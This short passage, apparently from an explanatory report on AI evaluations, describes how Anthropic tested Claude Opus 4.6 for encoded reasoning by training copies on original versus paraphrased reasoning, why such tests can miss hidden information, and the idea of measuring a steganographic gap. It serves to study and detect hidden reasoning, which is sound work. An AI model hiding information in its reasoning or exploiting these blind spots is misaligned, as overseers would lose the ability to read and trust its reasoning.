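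The available tests could also miss hidden information. Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 for encoded reasoning by training one copy of an earlier version on the model's original reasoning and another on a paraphrase. If the first copy performed better, the original wording might have contained useful hidden information, or the paraphraser might have damaged the reasoning. Equal performance would not rule out hidden information, because the paraphrase might have preserved it. Measuring the steganographic gap on the same reasoning would not require a perfect paraphraser, but auditors would still have to choose a task on which the hidden information made a difference.
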